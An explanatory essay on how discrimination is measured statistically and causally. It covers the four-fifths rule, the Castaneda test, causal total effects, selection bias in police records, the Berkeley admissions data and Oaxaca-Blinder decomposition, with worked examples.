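Under guidelines issued in 1978, US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule uses the relative chance, which is 0.71 for the lender with 800 applicants. That lender would fall below the four-fifths threshold if the rule covered loans as well as employment.

The four-fifths rule allows a risk difference of up to one fifth of the highest selection rate. An employer whose highest rate is 70% can have a gap of up to 14 percentage points, while one whose highest rate is 10% can have a gap of only 2. Rates of 10% and 1% would fail the rule with a ratio of 0.1, even though their risk difference of 0.09 meets the researchers' convention of a difference below 0.1. The figures in *Edwards* and *Chew* would pass, as would the 1985 figures in *Seymour-Smith*, which have a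 ratio of 0.89.

A difference small enough to pass the four-fifths rule may still amount to adverse impact under the guidelines if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged applicants disproportionately on grounds of race, sex or ethnic group. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) quotes these exceptions in its critique of how researchers on algorithmic fairness use the rule. Software that reports a ratio above 0.8 as a legal pass leaves out these exceptions, as well as the defendant's opportunity to justify a ratio below 0.8.

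### Counting standard deviations

American courts also ask whether a disparity could be due to chance. The usual method comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), in which the Supreme Court considered the selection of grand jurors in a Texas county. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. The calculation compares the actual number with the number that random selection would produce on average:

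- The expected number is 870 × 0.791, or about 688.
- The standard deviation, a measure of how far random selections typically stray from that average, is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12.
- The shortfall is 688 - 339 = 349, or about 29 standard deviations.

Romei and Ruggieri give the threshold as three standard deviations, though the justices wrote "two or three". The difference in *Castaneda* was 29 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance, and the state had offered too little evidence to rebut the presumption. *Castaneda* was a constitutional case about deliberate exclusion, so the statistics served as evidence of intent. Courts have since used the same reasoning in employment cases, including those about neutral rules.

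Romei and Ruggieri adapt the formula to a two-by-two table like the lender's. A quarter of the lender's 800 applicants are Black, so the expected number of loans to Black applicants is 130 of the 520 made. They received 100, a shortfall of 30. The standard deviation is √(520 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 9.9, so the shortfall is just over three standard deviations.

This understates the evidence because the formula assumes that each selection leaves the pool essentially unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for 870 people drawn from a county, but not for a lender that approves 65% of its applicants. The risk difference of 0.20 is 5 times its standard error of 0.04.

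The four-fifths rule and the standard-deviation test can lead to opposite conclusions. If the lender had 80 applicants and the same approval rates, its relative chance would still be 0.71, but the shortfall under the *Castaneda* formula would be 3 loans, or about one standard deviation. Conversely, a large employer can have a ratio close to 1 and a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered the Boston police department's use of hair tests for drugs. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, compared with about 0.3% of white officers' tests. The gap was one percentage point, and the ratio of pass rates was 0.99. The city relied on the four-fifths rule because this ratio was well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. The judges held that statistical significance was enough for a prima facie case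 and declined to require practical significance as well. They sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether the city could justify the test.

The decision makes the presumption easier to raise in large organisations, where even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. The gap in Boston was not obviously trivial, since an officer could lose his job over a positive test, and positive tests were more than four times as common among Black officers. But if courts do not filter out unimportant differences at the first stage, more employers will have to justify their practices at the next one.

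### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The US government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In an executive order on April 23, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review their pending cases. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, decided to close its remaining disparate-impact charges. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed with a rule on lending in 2026.

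Congress wrote disparate-impact liability for employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still sue their employers under the Act and use the same statistics. But in cases where the federal government might once have obtained the employer's records and done the calculations, workers now have to find a lawyer and pay for the analysis themselves.

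## When the risk difference equals the total causal effect

The total causal effect of a protected attribute is the change in the favourable-decision rate if everyone had the value c+ instead of c-. In symbols,

TE = P(e+|do(c+)) - P(e+|do(c-))

The notation do(c), introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that an intervention sets C to c. P(e+|c), without the "do", is the rate among people who have that value without any intervention. The risk difference therefore compares two groups of people, while the total effect compares the same population under two settings of the attribute. The effect is "total" because it includes every causal path from the attribute to the decision, even those a court would consider justified.

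Zhang and colleagues state that the risk difference equals the total causal effect in their model and call the proof straightforward, but they omit it. The proof is short and shows what an analyst has to assume before calling a gap in rates a causal effect.

### The proof

Suppose the bank that looks only at zip codes approves 80% of applicants from favoured zip codes and 40% of other applicants. A quarter of its applicants are Black. Of these, 25% live in a favoured zip code, compared with 75% of white applicants. The graph is race → zip code → loan, or C → Z → E.

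If a causal graph is correct and omits no common causes, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable. The factor is the probability of that variable's value given its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing directly into it. For this bank,

P(c, z, e) = P(c) × P(z|c) × P(e|z)

Race has no parents here, so its factor is the group's share of the applicants. The probability that an applicant is Black, lives in a favoured zip code and gets a loan is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 0.05. For a Black applicant from one of the other zip codes, it is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.40, or 0.075.

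Since an intervention cuts race off from its usual causes, the formula for it omits the factor for C and gives C the chosen value wherever it appears in the other factors. The result is the truncated factorisation:

P(z, e|do(c)) = P(z|c) × P(e|z)

Summing over the two kinds of zip code gives the approval rate under the intervention. If every applicant were Black, it would be 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 0.50.

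The observed rate comes from the definition of conditional probability. It is the probability of being in the group and getting a loan, divided by the probability of being in the group:

P(e+|c) = Σ P(c) × P(z|c) × P(e+|z) / P(c)

where Σ means adding up over the zip codes. P(c) is both a factor of every term and the divisor, so it cancels, and what remains is the rate under the intervention. For Black applicants the calculation is (0.05 + 0.075) / 0.25, which is again 0.50. For white applicants both rates are 0.70, so RD and TE are both 20 points.

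The same argument works for a graph of any size:

- Observed: P(e+|c) = Σ P(c|parents of C) × (all other factors) / P(c)
- Under intervention: P(e+|do(c)) = Σ (all other factors)

The sums now run over every combination of values of the other variables. If C has no parents, its factor is P(c), which cancels as before. If it has parents, its factor can vary between terms, so dividing by P(c) does not remove it.

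The analyst does not have to know anything about the mediators, because the same four counts give the total effect whether the bank considers income, credit history or many other things. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, call a model Markovian if the outside influences on each variable are independent of the outside influences on all the others. RD can equal TE even if the model is not Markovian. For example, a factory closure that changed who lived in an area and also made the bank reluctant to lend there would be a hidden common cause of zip code and loan, but RD would still equal TE as long as the closure had no connection with anyone's race. The assumption that C has no parents is also stricter than necessary, because RD still equals TE if the causes of C influence the decision only through C. The equality fails if something influences both C and the decision by separate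 routes.

### When group and decision share a cause

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in the north of a country and 1,000 in the south. People tend to adopt the religion common where they grow up, so members of the protected religion make up 80% of applicants in the north and 20% in the south. The lender approves 40% of northern applicants and 70% of southern applicants, whatever their religion.

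| | North | South | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group: applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Protected group: approvals | 320 | 140 | 460 (46%) |
| Comparison group: applicants | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Comparison group: approvals | 80 | 560 | 640 (64%) |

The risk difference is 18 points, but the total effect is zero. Changing everyone's religion would not change where they live, so the lender would still approve 40% of applicants in one region and 70% in the other. Half the applicants live in each region, so the overall approval rate would be 55% whichever religion they had.

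The cancellation fails because religion now has a parent. The observed rate for the protected group weights the regions by where its own members live, 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70%. The rate under intervention weights them by where everyone lives, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70%. An analyst who has recorded the common cause can therefore still calculate the total effect, using

P(e+|do(c)) = Σ P(e+|c, r) × P(r)

where r stands for the region.

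The table alone does not show that this is the right calculation. If the attribute were race instead, and housing discrimination had confined most of the protected group to the north, region would be a mediator. The total effect calculated from the same 2,000 applications would then be 18 points.

The spurious effect is the part of the gap that the total effect leaves over, RD minus TE. It is 18 points in the religious example and zero in the racial one. (The total effect can itself be divided into direct and indirect effects.)

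Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, give an extreme case in which the risk difference and the total effect differ. A company hires everyone with a high level of education and nobody else. Education reduces religious participation in this imaginary society, and the company's records show a risk difference of 100 percentage points between the hiring rates of believers and non-believers. When a rejected applicant sues, an expert witness calculates the total effect and five other causal measures, and all six are zero. The company correctly explains that the whole gap comes from education's influence on both religion and hiring.

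The company has a good reason to care about education, but a spurious effect can also come from a rule that nobody can justify. The lender with two regions has put members of one religion at an 18-point disadvantage by being stricter in the north. British claimants would only have to link that rule to the disadvantage, which is easy here, and the lender would then have to justify the rule. Plečko and Bareinboim also include spurious mechanisms among those that matter for disparate impact. A total effect of zero is therefore not a defence to a claim of indirect discrimination.

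### Attributes fixed at birth

The usual reason for assuming that C has no causes is that people are born with their sex and race. Causes come before their effects, so nothing later in a person's life, such as schooling, job or current address, can have caused either. This reasoning does not apply to religion or marital status. Income, for example, may affect both whether people marry and whether they get a loan.

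It also doesn't rule out causes from before birth. Children get their race from their parents, and often their first home and some of their wealth too. Suppose past discrimination left a Black family poor, and their daughter now has no savings to show a lender. An intervention that changed only her race, at birth, would leave her parents just as poor. Her lack of savings would then contribute to the spurious effect, although few people would say it was unrelated to race.

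Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, point out that an analyst could start even earlier than birth, with the race of a child's parents. The family's poverty would then be part of the total effect. The size of the effect, and therefore whether RD equals it, depends on when the imagined intervention takes place.

Birthplace raises the same problem. If the two regions in the table were places of birth and the groups were races, an intervention on race at birth would again have no effect on lending, because it would not change where anyone was born. Age can also be connected with group membership. A group that immigrated recently may be younger than the rest of the population, and a lender that wants a long credit history will approve fewer of its members. Plečko and Bareinboim allow for such a connection in their analysis of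 COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict reoffending. COMPAS classifies non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph includes possible common causes of race and age, and of race and sex, so some of the 9 points could be spurious.

The argument from birth works better for sex. Rich and poor families in every region have sons and daughters in nearly equal numbers, so ancestry and birthplace are unlikely to confound the comparison much. Gaebler and colleagues add that one could regard sex as assigned at conception, though discrimination researchers are rarely interested in that moment.

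An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and treat variables as confounders when they are not. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, tested their software on US census records, with an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. In one analysis, they treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. Men were about 19 points more likely than women to have a high income, and the direct effect of gender accounted for about 16 of those points. In another analysis, the confounders were native country and "relationship", a person's position in the family, and the mediators were hours and occupation. The gap was 17.4 points, but the total effect accounted for only 0.5. The spurious effect was 16.8 points, or 97% of the gap, and almost all of it came from "relationship". Berarducci and colleagues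 concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

That conclusion is not convincing. The possible values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife", so a person's sex helps determine the entry, not the reverse. "Relationship" is therefore a mediator, and any part of the gap that passes through it is part of the total effect. The first analysis has a similar fault, because education does not cause sex either. If sex has no common cause with income and the sample is sound, the whole 17.4-point gap is a total effect, whether or not it should be called discrimination.

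### Data selected on something the attribute affects

The proof also assumes that the data describe the whole population, or a sample chosen without regard to anything that C affects. Police records often do not meet this condition, because they cover only people whom officers decided to stop.

Consider a town with equal numbers of people in the protected and comparison groups. In each group, 20% behave threateningly, and the police stop all of them. Of the rest, the police stop 50% of the protected group and 12.5% of the comparison group. Once they have stopped someone, officers use force against 50% of those who behaved threateningly and 10% of those who did not, regardless of group. For every 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

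| | Protected group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Stops of threatening people | 200 | 200 |
| Stops of other people | 400 | 100 |
| All stops | 600 | 300 |
| Uses of force | 100 + 40 = 140 | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| Force as a share of stops | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Force as a share of the population | 14% | 11% |

If avoiding force counts as the favourable outcome, RD is 3 points in the population and -13.3 points in the records. If group membership has no common cause with behaviour, the 3-point difference in the population is the total effect. An analyst with only the records would think the police were biased against the comparison group.

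The police create this illusion by stopping so many harmless people in the protected group. Threatening people make up two-thirds of the comparison group's stops but only a third of the protected group's. Group and behaviour are unrelated in the town as a whole but related among people the police have stopped, because both affect who gets stopped. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as being stopped, a collider, and the distortion from selecting on it is a form of selection bias.

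Loan files have the same problem if race affects who applies. Suppose Black people with weak finances don't apply because they expect a refusal, while white people with equally weak finances do. The Black applicants will then be unusually creditworthy, and the risk difference will understate the effect of race on getting a loan. Tribunals can introduce a similar bias when they choose the pool for comparison, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal did when it left out the prison chaplains hired before 2002.

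Selection on the decision itself also distorts RD. If the lender with 800 applicants kept every approved file but discarded a random half of the refusals, the approval rates would appear to be 66.7% for Black applicants and 82.4% for white applicants, and RD would fall from 20 points to 15.7. The odds ratio would still be 2.33, because losing half the refusals halves the odds of denial in both groups.

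### The dispute over police records

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argued that this kind of selection undermines much of the research on race and police use of force. They study encounters, which include any occasion when an officer sees a civilian. They define the effect of race by imagining the civilian replaced with someone of another race who is doing the same thing at the same time and place. This avoids the question of what it would mean to change one person's race.

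Police encounters fall into four types, depending on whom officers would stop. In some, such as an assault, they would stop anyone. In others, perhaps jaywalking, they would stop a minority civilian but not a white one. There may be a few in which they would stop only a white civilian, and there are many in which they would stop nobody. If officers discriminate only against minorities, the white civilians in the records all come from encounters of the first type, while the minority civilians come from both the first and the second. Controlling for the recorded circumstances may not make the two groups comparable, since officers also react to things they never write down.

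Knox and colleagues correct for the selection with four main assumptions:

- Officers record every encounter in which they use force.
- They never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would ignore a minority civilian.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters where they would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian.
- After adjustment for recorded circumstances, officers meet white and minority civilians in comparable situations.

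The method also requires an outside estimate of how many minority stops are discriminatory. In the imaginary town, half are, because the police would have stopped only 300 of the 600 people if they had belonged to the comparison group. Officers used force in 30 of the 300 discriminatory stops, so 30 of the 140 uses of force against the protected group, or 21%, would not have happened without discrimination. These 30 uses of force per 1,000 people equal the total effect of 3 percentage points.

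For New York from 2003 to 2013, an analysis that ignored selection would estimate that the police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that was discriminatory, from 10% to 39%. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are hard to verify. Their figures do not include the effects of sending more officers to minority neighbourhoods, because each comparison starts with an encounter.

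*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) warns that even a correct estimate of the effect among stopped people can mislead. The paper constructs cases in which police discriminate against minorities in both stops and force, yet the average effect of race among stopped people has the opposite sign. This can happen if most civilians are white and police would stop only a white person in some encounters. The records then contain many white people who would not have been stopped, or subjected to any force, had they belonged to a minority.

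They proposed estimating a ratio for all encounters instead:

risk ratio for force = ratio in the stop records × (odds that a stopped person is from the minority / odds that a person the police see is from the minority)

In the imaginary town, the ratio in the records is 23.3/36.7, or 0.64. The odds that a stopped person belongs to the protected group are 600 to 300, and the odds for people in general are even, so the correction factor is 2. Multiplying gives 1.27, the true ratio of 14% to 11%. The ratio has a practical advantage over the risk difference here because the total number of people the police saw, which is needed to calculate the risk difference, cancels out of the ratio's formula.

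For New York, the ratio of Black to white risk was 1.29 in the stop records. After correction it was 13.6 or 32.3, depending on which of two national surveys was used to estimate whom the police see. Zhao and colleagues call these survey data crude approximations. One survey counts residents and the other covers people's reported contact with the police, but neither records whom the police see. If officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they see Black residents more often than population figures suggest, and the correction is too large. Provided the police do discriminate in stops, the result is good evidence that 1.29 is too low, but not that the true ratio is 13 or 32.

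Gaebler and colleagues defend a narrower kind of study. They consider a prosecutor who reads an officer's report and decides whether to charge the arrested person. The officer may have discriminated in making the arrest, but the arrest came before the prosecutor learned the person's race. One can therefore ask how the charging rate among arrested people would change if the same files described them as white instead of Black. The attribute in this question is race as the prosecutor perceives it, so it does not affect the arrest.

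To estimate the effect of perceived race on charging from records, the researcher groups similar cases, compares charging rates by race within each group and averages the differences. Every group must include both Black and white people. The method also requires what Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability, which means that among arrested people with the same recorded features, the prosecutor's perception of race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would have decided under either perception. In simulations, their estimates were accurate however much the officers discriminated in arrests, as long as the analysis included everything the prosecutor used. When they left out the officers' reports, they underestimated discrimination in all 25 settings they tried.

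They then analysed felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of white arrestees. After they adjusted for criminal history, the alleged offence and other features of the case, the rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Men were 2.5 points more likely than similar women to face charges. These figures exclude any discrimination in making arrests or writing reports, so the racial effect could be small at this stage but large over the whole process.

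In a reply to an early draft, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) called subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition. If police stop minority civilians for both jaywalking and assault but white civilians only for assault, the condition requires officers to be equally violent towards jaywalkers and people committing assault. If the encounters also differ in other unrecorded ways, the condition holds only when the bias from those differences exactly offsets the bias from selection. Another comment on the dispute, *bias both ways*, describes the condition as more of a border than an edge, because the bias can reverse on the other side. A study would then overestimate one type of discrimination while underestimating another even more severely.

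The objection is strong when the records leave out something important. In the imaginary town, an analyst who does not know how people behaved will find the misleading gap of 13.3 points. An analyst who does know can compare people who behaved the same way, and will find that in both groups officers used force against 50% of threatening people and 10% of the others. The condition then holds without any lucky cancellation, because officers considered only behaviour once they had made a stop. Researchers are more likely to have all the information that a prosecutor used when deciding from a written file than all the information that an officer used in the street. In the revised version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues accept that discrimination in officers' use of force is "challenging" to measure, because it is hard to imagine changing a civilian's race partway through an encounter with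 one officer.

The two camps are also measuring different effects. In the town, race has no effect on force after a stop, and a well-designed study of the stop records would find this. The total effect is still 3 points, all of it due to police decisions about whom to stop, and nobody can calculate it from those records without knowing how many people the police did not stop.

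## Explained and unexplained differences

Even a correct total effect does not show whether a gap in loan approvals comes from a prejudiced loan officer or a rule about income. An older method tries to separate such sources without a causal graph, by comparing members of the two groups who have similar relevant characteristics, such as qualifications or experience. Any part of the gap that comes from differences in these characteristics counts as explained. The rest is unexplained, and many analysts have called it discrimination.

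### Berkeley, 1973

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%), so the risk difference was 9.7 percentage points. The figure of 9 points given in some accounts comes from subtracting the rounded percentages, 44 and 35. If the university had admitted men and women at the same rate, it would have admitted about 277 more women, and chance alone would almost never produce so large a shortfall.

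Because departments made most of the decisions, Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible. They set aside 16 of the 101 departments that had either no female applicants or no rejections. Of the other 85, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

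Men and women had applied to different departments, which explained the difference. Women made up almost two-thirds of applicants to English but 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be hard for anyone to enter. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the individual groups.

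Textbooks often illustrate the paradox with only the six largest departments, where the gap was about 14 points. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give these figures, from which the last column follows:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | -20 points |
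| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | -5 points |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 3 points |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | -2 points |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 4 points |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | -1 point |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | 14 points (before rounding) |

Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. To remove the effect of these choices, Freedman and colleagues averaged the six admission rates for each sex, giving each department the same weight for women as for men. The averages were 39% for men and 43% for women, reversing the gap. Almost all of the women's lead comes from department A, because the small gaps in the other five departments nearly cancel out.

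### Comparing within strata

Stratification means dividing people into groups that are alike in some respect and comparing only within those groups. The usual way to combine the results is the Mantel-Haenszel test, which Bickel and colleagues applied to the whole campus. For each department, they multiplied the number of female applicants by the admission rate for all its applicants. Department A admitted 64% of all applicants, so at that rate about 70 of its 108 female applicants would have got in. It actually admitted 89, which is 19 more.

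The test adds up the surpluses and shortfalls and compares the total with its standard deviation, much as the Supreme Court did with jurors in *Castaneda*. Berkeley's departments were expected to admit about 1,433 women and admitted 1,493. The surplus of 60 was nearly three standard deviations, which would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. In the four previous years, the result had ranged from a shortfall of 4 women to a surplus of 25, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

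A total near zero can conceal opposite biases. If one department admits 50 too few women and another admits 50 too many, the differences cancel and the test detects no bias. Checking each department separately avoids this problem but produces false alarms. In the Berkeley department with the strongest evidence of bias against women, a gap at least as large would arise by chance only 7 times in 10,000. But across 85 departments, the chance of at least one such result was nearly 6%.

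### Conditional discrimination

The same issue arises when programmers try to remove discrimination from software. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, objected to methods that force the overall acceptance rates of two groups to be equal. They imagined a university with two programmes, whose male and female applicants are equally capable:

| | Medicine | Computer science | Both |
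|---|---|---|---|
| Women applying | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Women admitted | 15% | 35% | 19% |
| Men applying | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Men admitted | 25% | 45% | 41% |

The overall gap is 22 points, although each programme has a gap of only 10. Žliobaitė and colleagues treat the choice of programme as an explanatory attribute, meaning one that can justify a difference in admission rates. They calculate the gap that would remain if each programme admitted men and women at the same rate, the midpoint of their two current rates. Medicine would then admit 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, so 24% of women and 36% of men would get in overall. This 12-point gap is the explained part, and Žliobaitė and colleagues call the remaining 10 points bad discrimination. Software that removed all 22 points would have to favour women within the programmes.

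Using each programme's actual admission rate for all applicants, instead of the midpoint, understates discrimination. These rates are 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, which would make 15.6 points of the difference explained and only 6.4 unexplained. Medicine's overall rate is low partly because the programme discriminates against women, who are most of its applicants, so some of the discrimination would be mistaken for high standards. Software that learned these rates would continue to admit too few applicants to medicine, the programme that women prefer.

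One advantage of the overall rates is that they keep the number of places in each programme the same. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that this may be more reasonable for a university that ranks all its applicants after a deadline, whereas a lender can approve anyone who qualifies. The Mantel-Haenszel test also uses overall rates. In this example, women received 32 fewer places than they would have at those rates, and 100 fewer than they would have at the men's admission rates.

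### The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder formula

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a general method for splitting a difference between two rates in 1955. She wanted to know, for example, how much of a difference in death rates was due to one population being older. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder knew nothing of her work when they published similar methods for wages in 1973. Their formula is

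mean gap = (X+ - X-)b+ + X-(b+ - b-)

where X+ and X- are the average characteristics of the comparison and protected groups, and b+ and b- are the rates at which an employer rewards those characteristics. The term (X+ - X-)b+ is the explained component, due to differences in characteristics. The term X-(b+ - b-) is the unexplained component, due to differences in how the same characteristics are rewarded. With several characteristics, the analyst calculates both terms for each one and adds them up.

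Suppose a firm pays everyone £20,000 plus £2,000 per year of experience for men and £1,500 for women. The men have 12 years of experience on average and the women 10, so average pay is £44,000 for men and £35,000 for women. The gap of £9,000 divides as follows:

- Explained: (12 - 10) × £2,000 = £4,000
- Unexplained: 10 × (£2,000 - £1,500) = £5,000

Any difference between the groups in the basic £20,000 would also be part of the unexplained component. With real data, economists estimate the rates of reward by fitting a separate regression to each group, usually with the logarithm of wages as the outcome.

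The unexplained £5,000 is the difference between what the women earn and what they would earn, with their own experience, if the firm paid them as it pays men. This comparison resembles the legal test of how a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have fared, but it compares averages and accounts only for the characteristics in the formula.

For admissions, the X values are the shares of each group applying to each department, and the b values are the admission rates there. Kitagawa used the average of the two groups' rates in place of b+, so her method gives the same 12 and 10 points as the method of Žliobaitė and colleagues. Oaxaca and Sierminska prove that the regression method gives the same results as Kitagawa's if the outcome is yes or no, all the characteristics are categories, and the analyst uses ordinary linear regression with the same average. They add that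 Kitagawa's method needs only the rates and proportions, so a university could let outsiders do the calculation without sharing individual files.

Other fields use the same algebra for other purposes. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) compares its use in genetics and economics. The geneticist Ronald Fisher was interested in the first term, which for him was the change in gene frequencies. Economists often care more about the second because it may contain hidden discrimination.

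### Characteristics left out of the comparison

The unexplained component also includes the effect of every relevant characteristic the analyst did not measure. If men had more training than women with the same experience, and the firm rewarded training, some of the £5,000 would be pay for their extra training. If the women had more training, £5,000 would be too low an estimate of discrimination.

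An omitted characteristic can even reverse the apparent direction of discrimination. Suppose that 800 of the women in the imaginary university apply to computer science and 200 to medicine, while the men do the opposite. If each programme's admission rates for women and men stayed the same, the university would admit 31% of women and 29% of men. An analyst who ignored programmes would think the university slightly favoured women, even though both programmes admit women at a rate 10 percentage points lower than men.

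In their Berkeley study, Bickel and colleagues assumed that the men and women applying to each field were equally qualified. They considered checking this against test scores and undergraduate grades but thought the practical difficulties were enormous. If the women were better qualified, equal admission rates could have hidden discrimination against them. Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, adjusted for qualifications when they studied four graduate programmes at the University of North Carolina.

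One reply is to collect better data. Economists like to study professional sport for this reason, since baseball records include every player's hits, home runs and stolen bases. Another reply is to claim less. Romei and Ruggieri quote the sociologist Quillian's view that a decomposition shows how much of a gap the measured factors explain, but does not measure discrimination itself. That limit is sensible, but it means that an unexplained gap is only a reason to investigate further.

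### Controls that discrimination has shaped

Controlling for more characteristics can make the estimate worse. If a firm gives bonuses mainly to men, and an analyst compares only men and women with the same bonus record, part of the discrimination will count as explained. Romei and Ruggieri call this included-variable bias. The Employment Appeal Tribunal made a similar mistake with the prison chaplains, whose lengths of service differed because of the Prison Service's own hiring policy.

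A harder case is the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, a test of cognitive skills used in studies of American men's wages. Controlling for the men's adolescent scores greatly reduces the wage gap between Black and white workers. Researchers disagree about whether the test measures intelligence, the quality of a person's schooling, or something else. If Black children went to worse schools because of their race, then controlling for the scores removes part of the effect of race on wages.

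The usual defence of such a control is that employers are not responsible for what happened at school. This is reasonable if the question is whether employers pay equally skilled people equally, but not if the question is how much race affects earnings. It also does not settle a claim of indirect discrimination. Duke Power had to justify requiring a diploma even though it was not responsible for North Carolina's segregated schools.

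Bickel and colleagues judged Berkeley's admissions committees to be fair on the whole but thought that upbringing and education had "shunted" women towards crowded and less well-funded fields. Departments requiring more mathematics tended to be easier to enter, and fewer women had the preparation for them. The choice of department therefore explains the gap in admission rates, but it does not show that women had the same opportunities as men. The university also bears some responsibility for the gap if it decides how many places to fund in each department.

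Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of explanatory attributes to the law or to experts. In US census data, they found that "relationship", the entry that Berarducci and colleagues treated as a confounder, accounted for much of the gap in income between men and women, but they doubted that it was a good justification. Working hours seemed more acceptable to them, though someone who thinks that women work shorter hours because of unequal childcare duties may disagree. (How to class mediators as justified or unjustified is a separate problem from calculating their contribution.)

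### Whose rates to use

Exchanging the groups gives another version of the formula, (X+ - X-)b- + X+(b+ - b-). For the firm with unequal pay for experience, the explained component is then £3,000 and the unexplained component £6,000. Both versions add up to £9,000, and the data do not determine which one to use.

The choice of standard matters more for Berkeley's six largest departments. If the men's admission rates are the standard, the unexplained part of the 14-point gap is about zero, because women's overall admission rate was about what it would have been if each department had admitted them at the men's rate. If the women's rates are the standard, the explained part is about 21 points and the unexplained part about -7. Men's overall rate would have been about 7 points higher at the women's rates, mainly because many men applied to department A, where the women's rate was 20 points higher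 than the men's. Few women applied there, so that difference barely affects the calculation based on men's rates.

In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found that the explained component can change sign depending on which group is the reference. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference group, they explained -0.7 points, as if the men had arrived in slightly better condition.

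The negative figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign is not firmly established. Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, a component changed sign in 27 subsets, but only two of the reversals were significant at the 5% level. TabPFN, a pretrained AI model for tables of data, produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. More flexible models therefore do not solve the problem and may make it more common.

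Economists have proposed several compromises. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the main ones are all weighted averages of the outcomes a person would receive under each group's treatment. Reimers gives the groups equal weight, while Cotton weights them by their overall size. Neumark weights them by their shares among people with the same characteristics. In the example of medicine and computer science, this means using each programme's overall admission rate, which reduces the unexplained part from 10 points to 6.4. Flachaire and Picard prove that Neumark's method always gives a smaller unexplained part than the other standard choices if the gap in treatment is the same for everyone, but it may not if the gap varies.

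They argue that the choice of reference group should depend on an economic theory of what people would earn without discrimination. If employers underpay women, men's wages are a natural standard, but if they overpay men, women's wages may be better. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting the results for both reference groups, because averaging two figures with opposite signs hides the disagreement. Reporting both is useful even to someone with a firm theory, since a large difference between the results shows that the gap in treatment varies with people's characteristics. At Berkeley, such a difference would have led an analyst to department A.

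### What the formula assumes about causes

*Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026), a British study of differences by ethnicity and gender, notes that the Oaxaca-Blinder method does not assume any causal order among the variables. This makes the method easy to apply, but an analyst who calls the explained component justified and the unexplained component discrimination is making causal assumptions.

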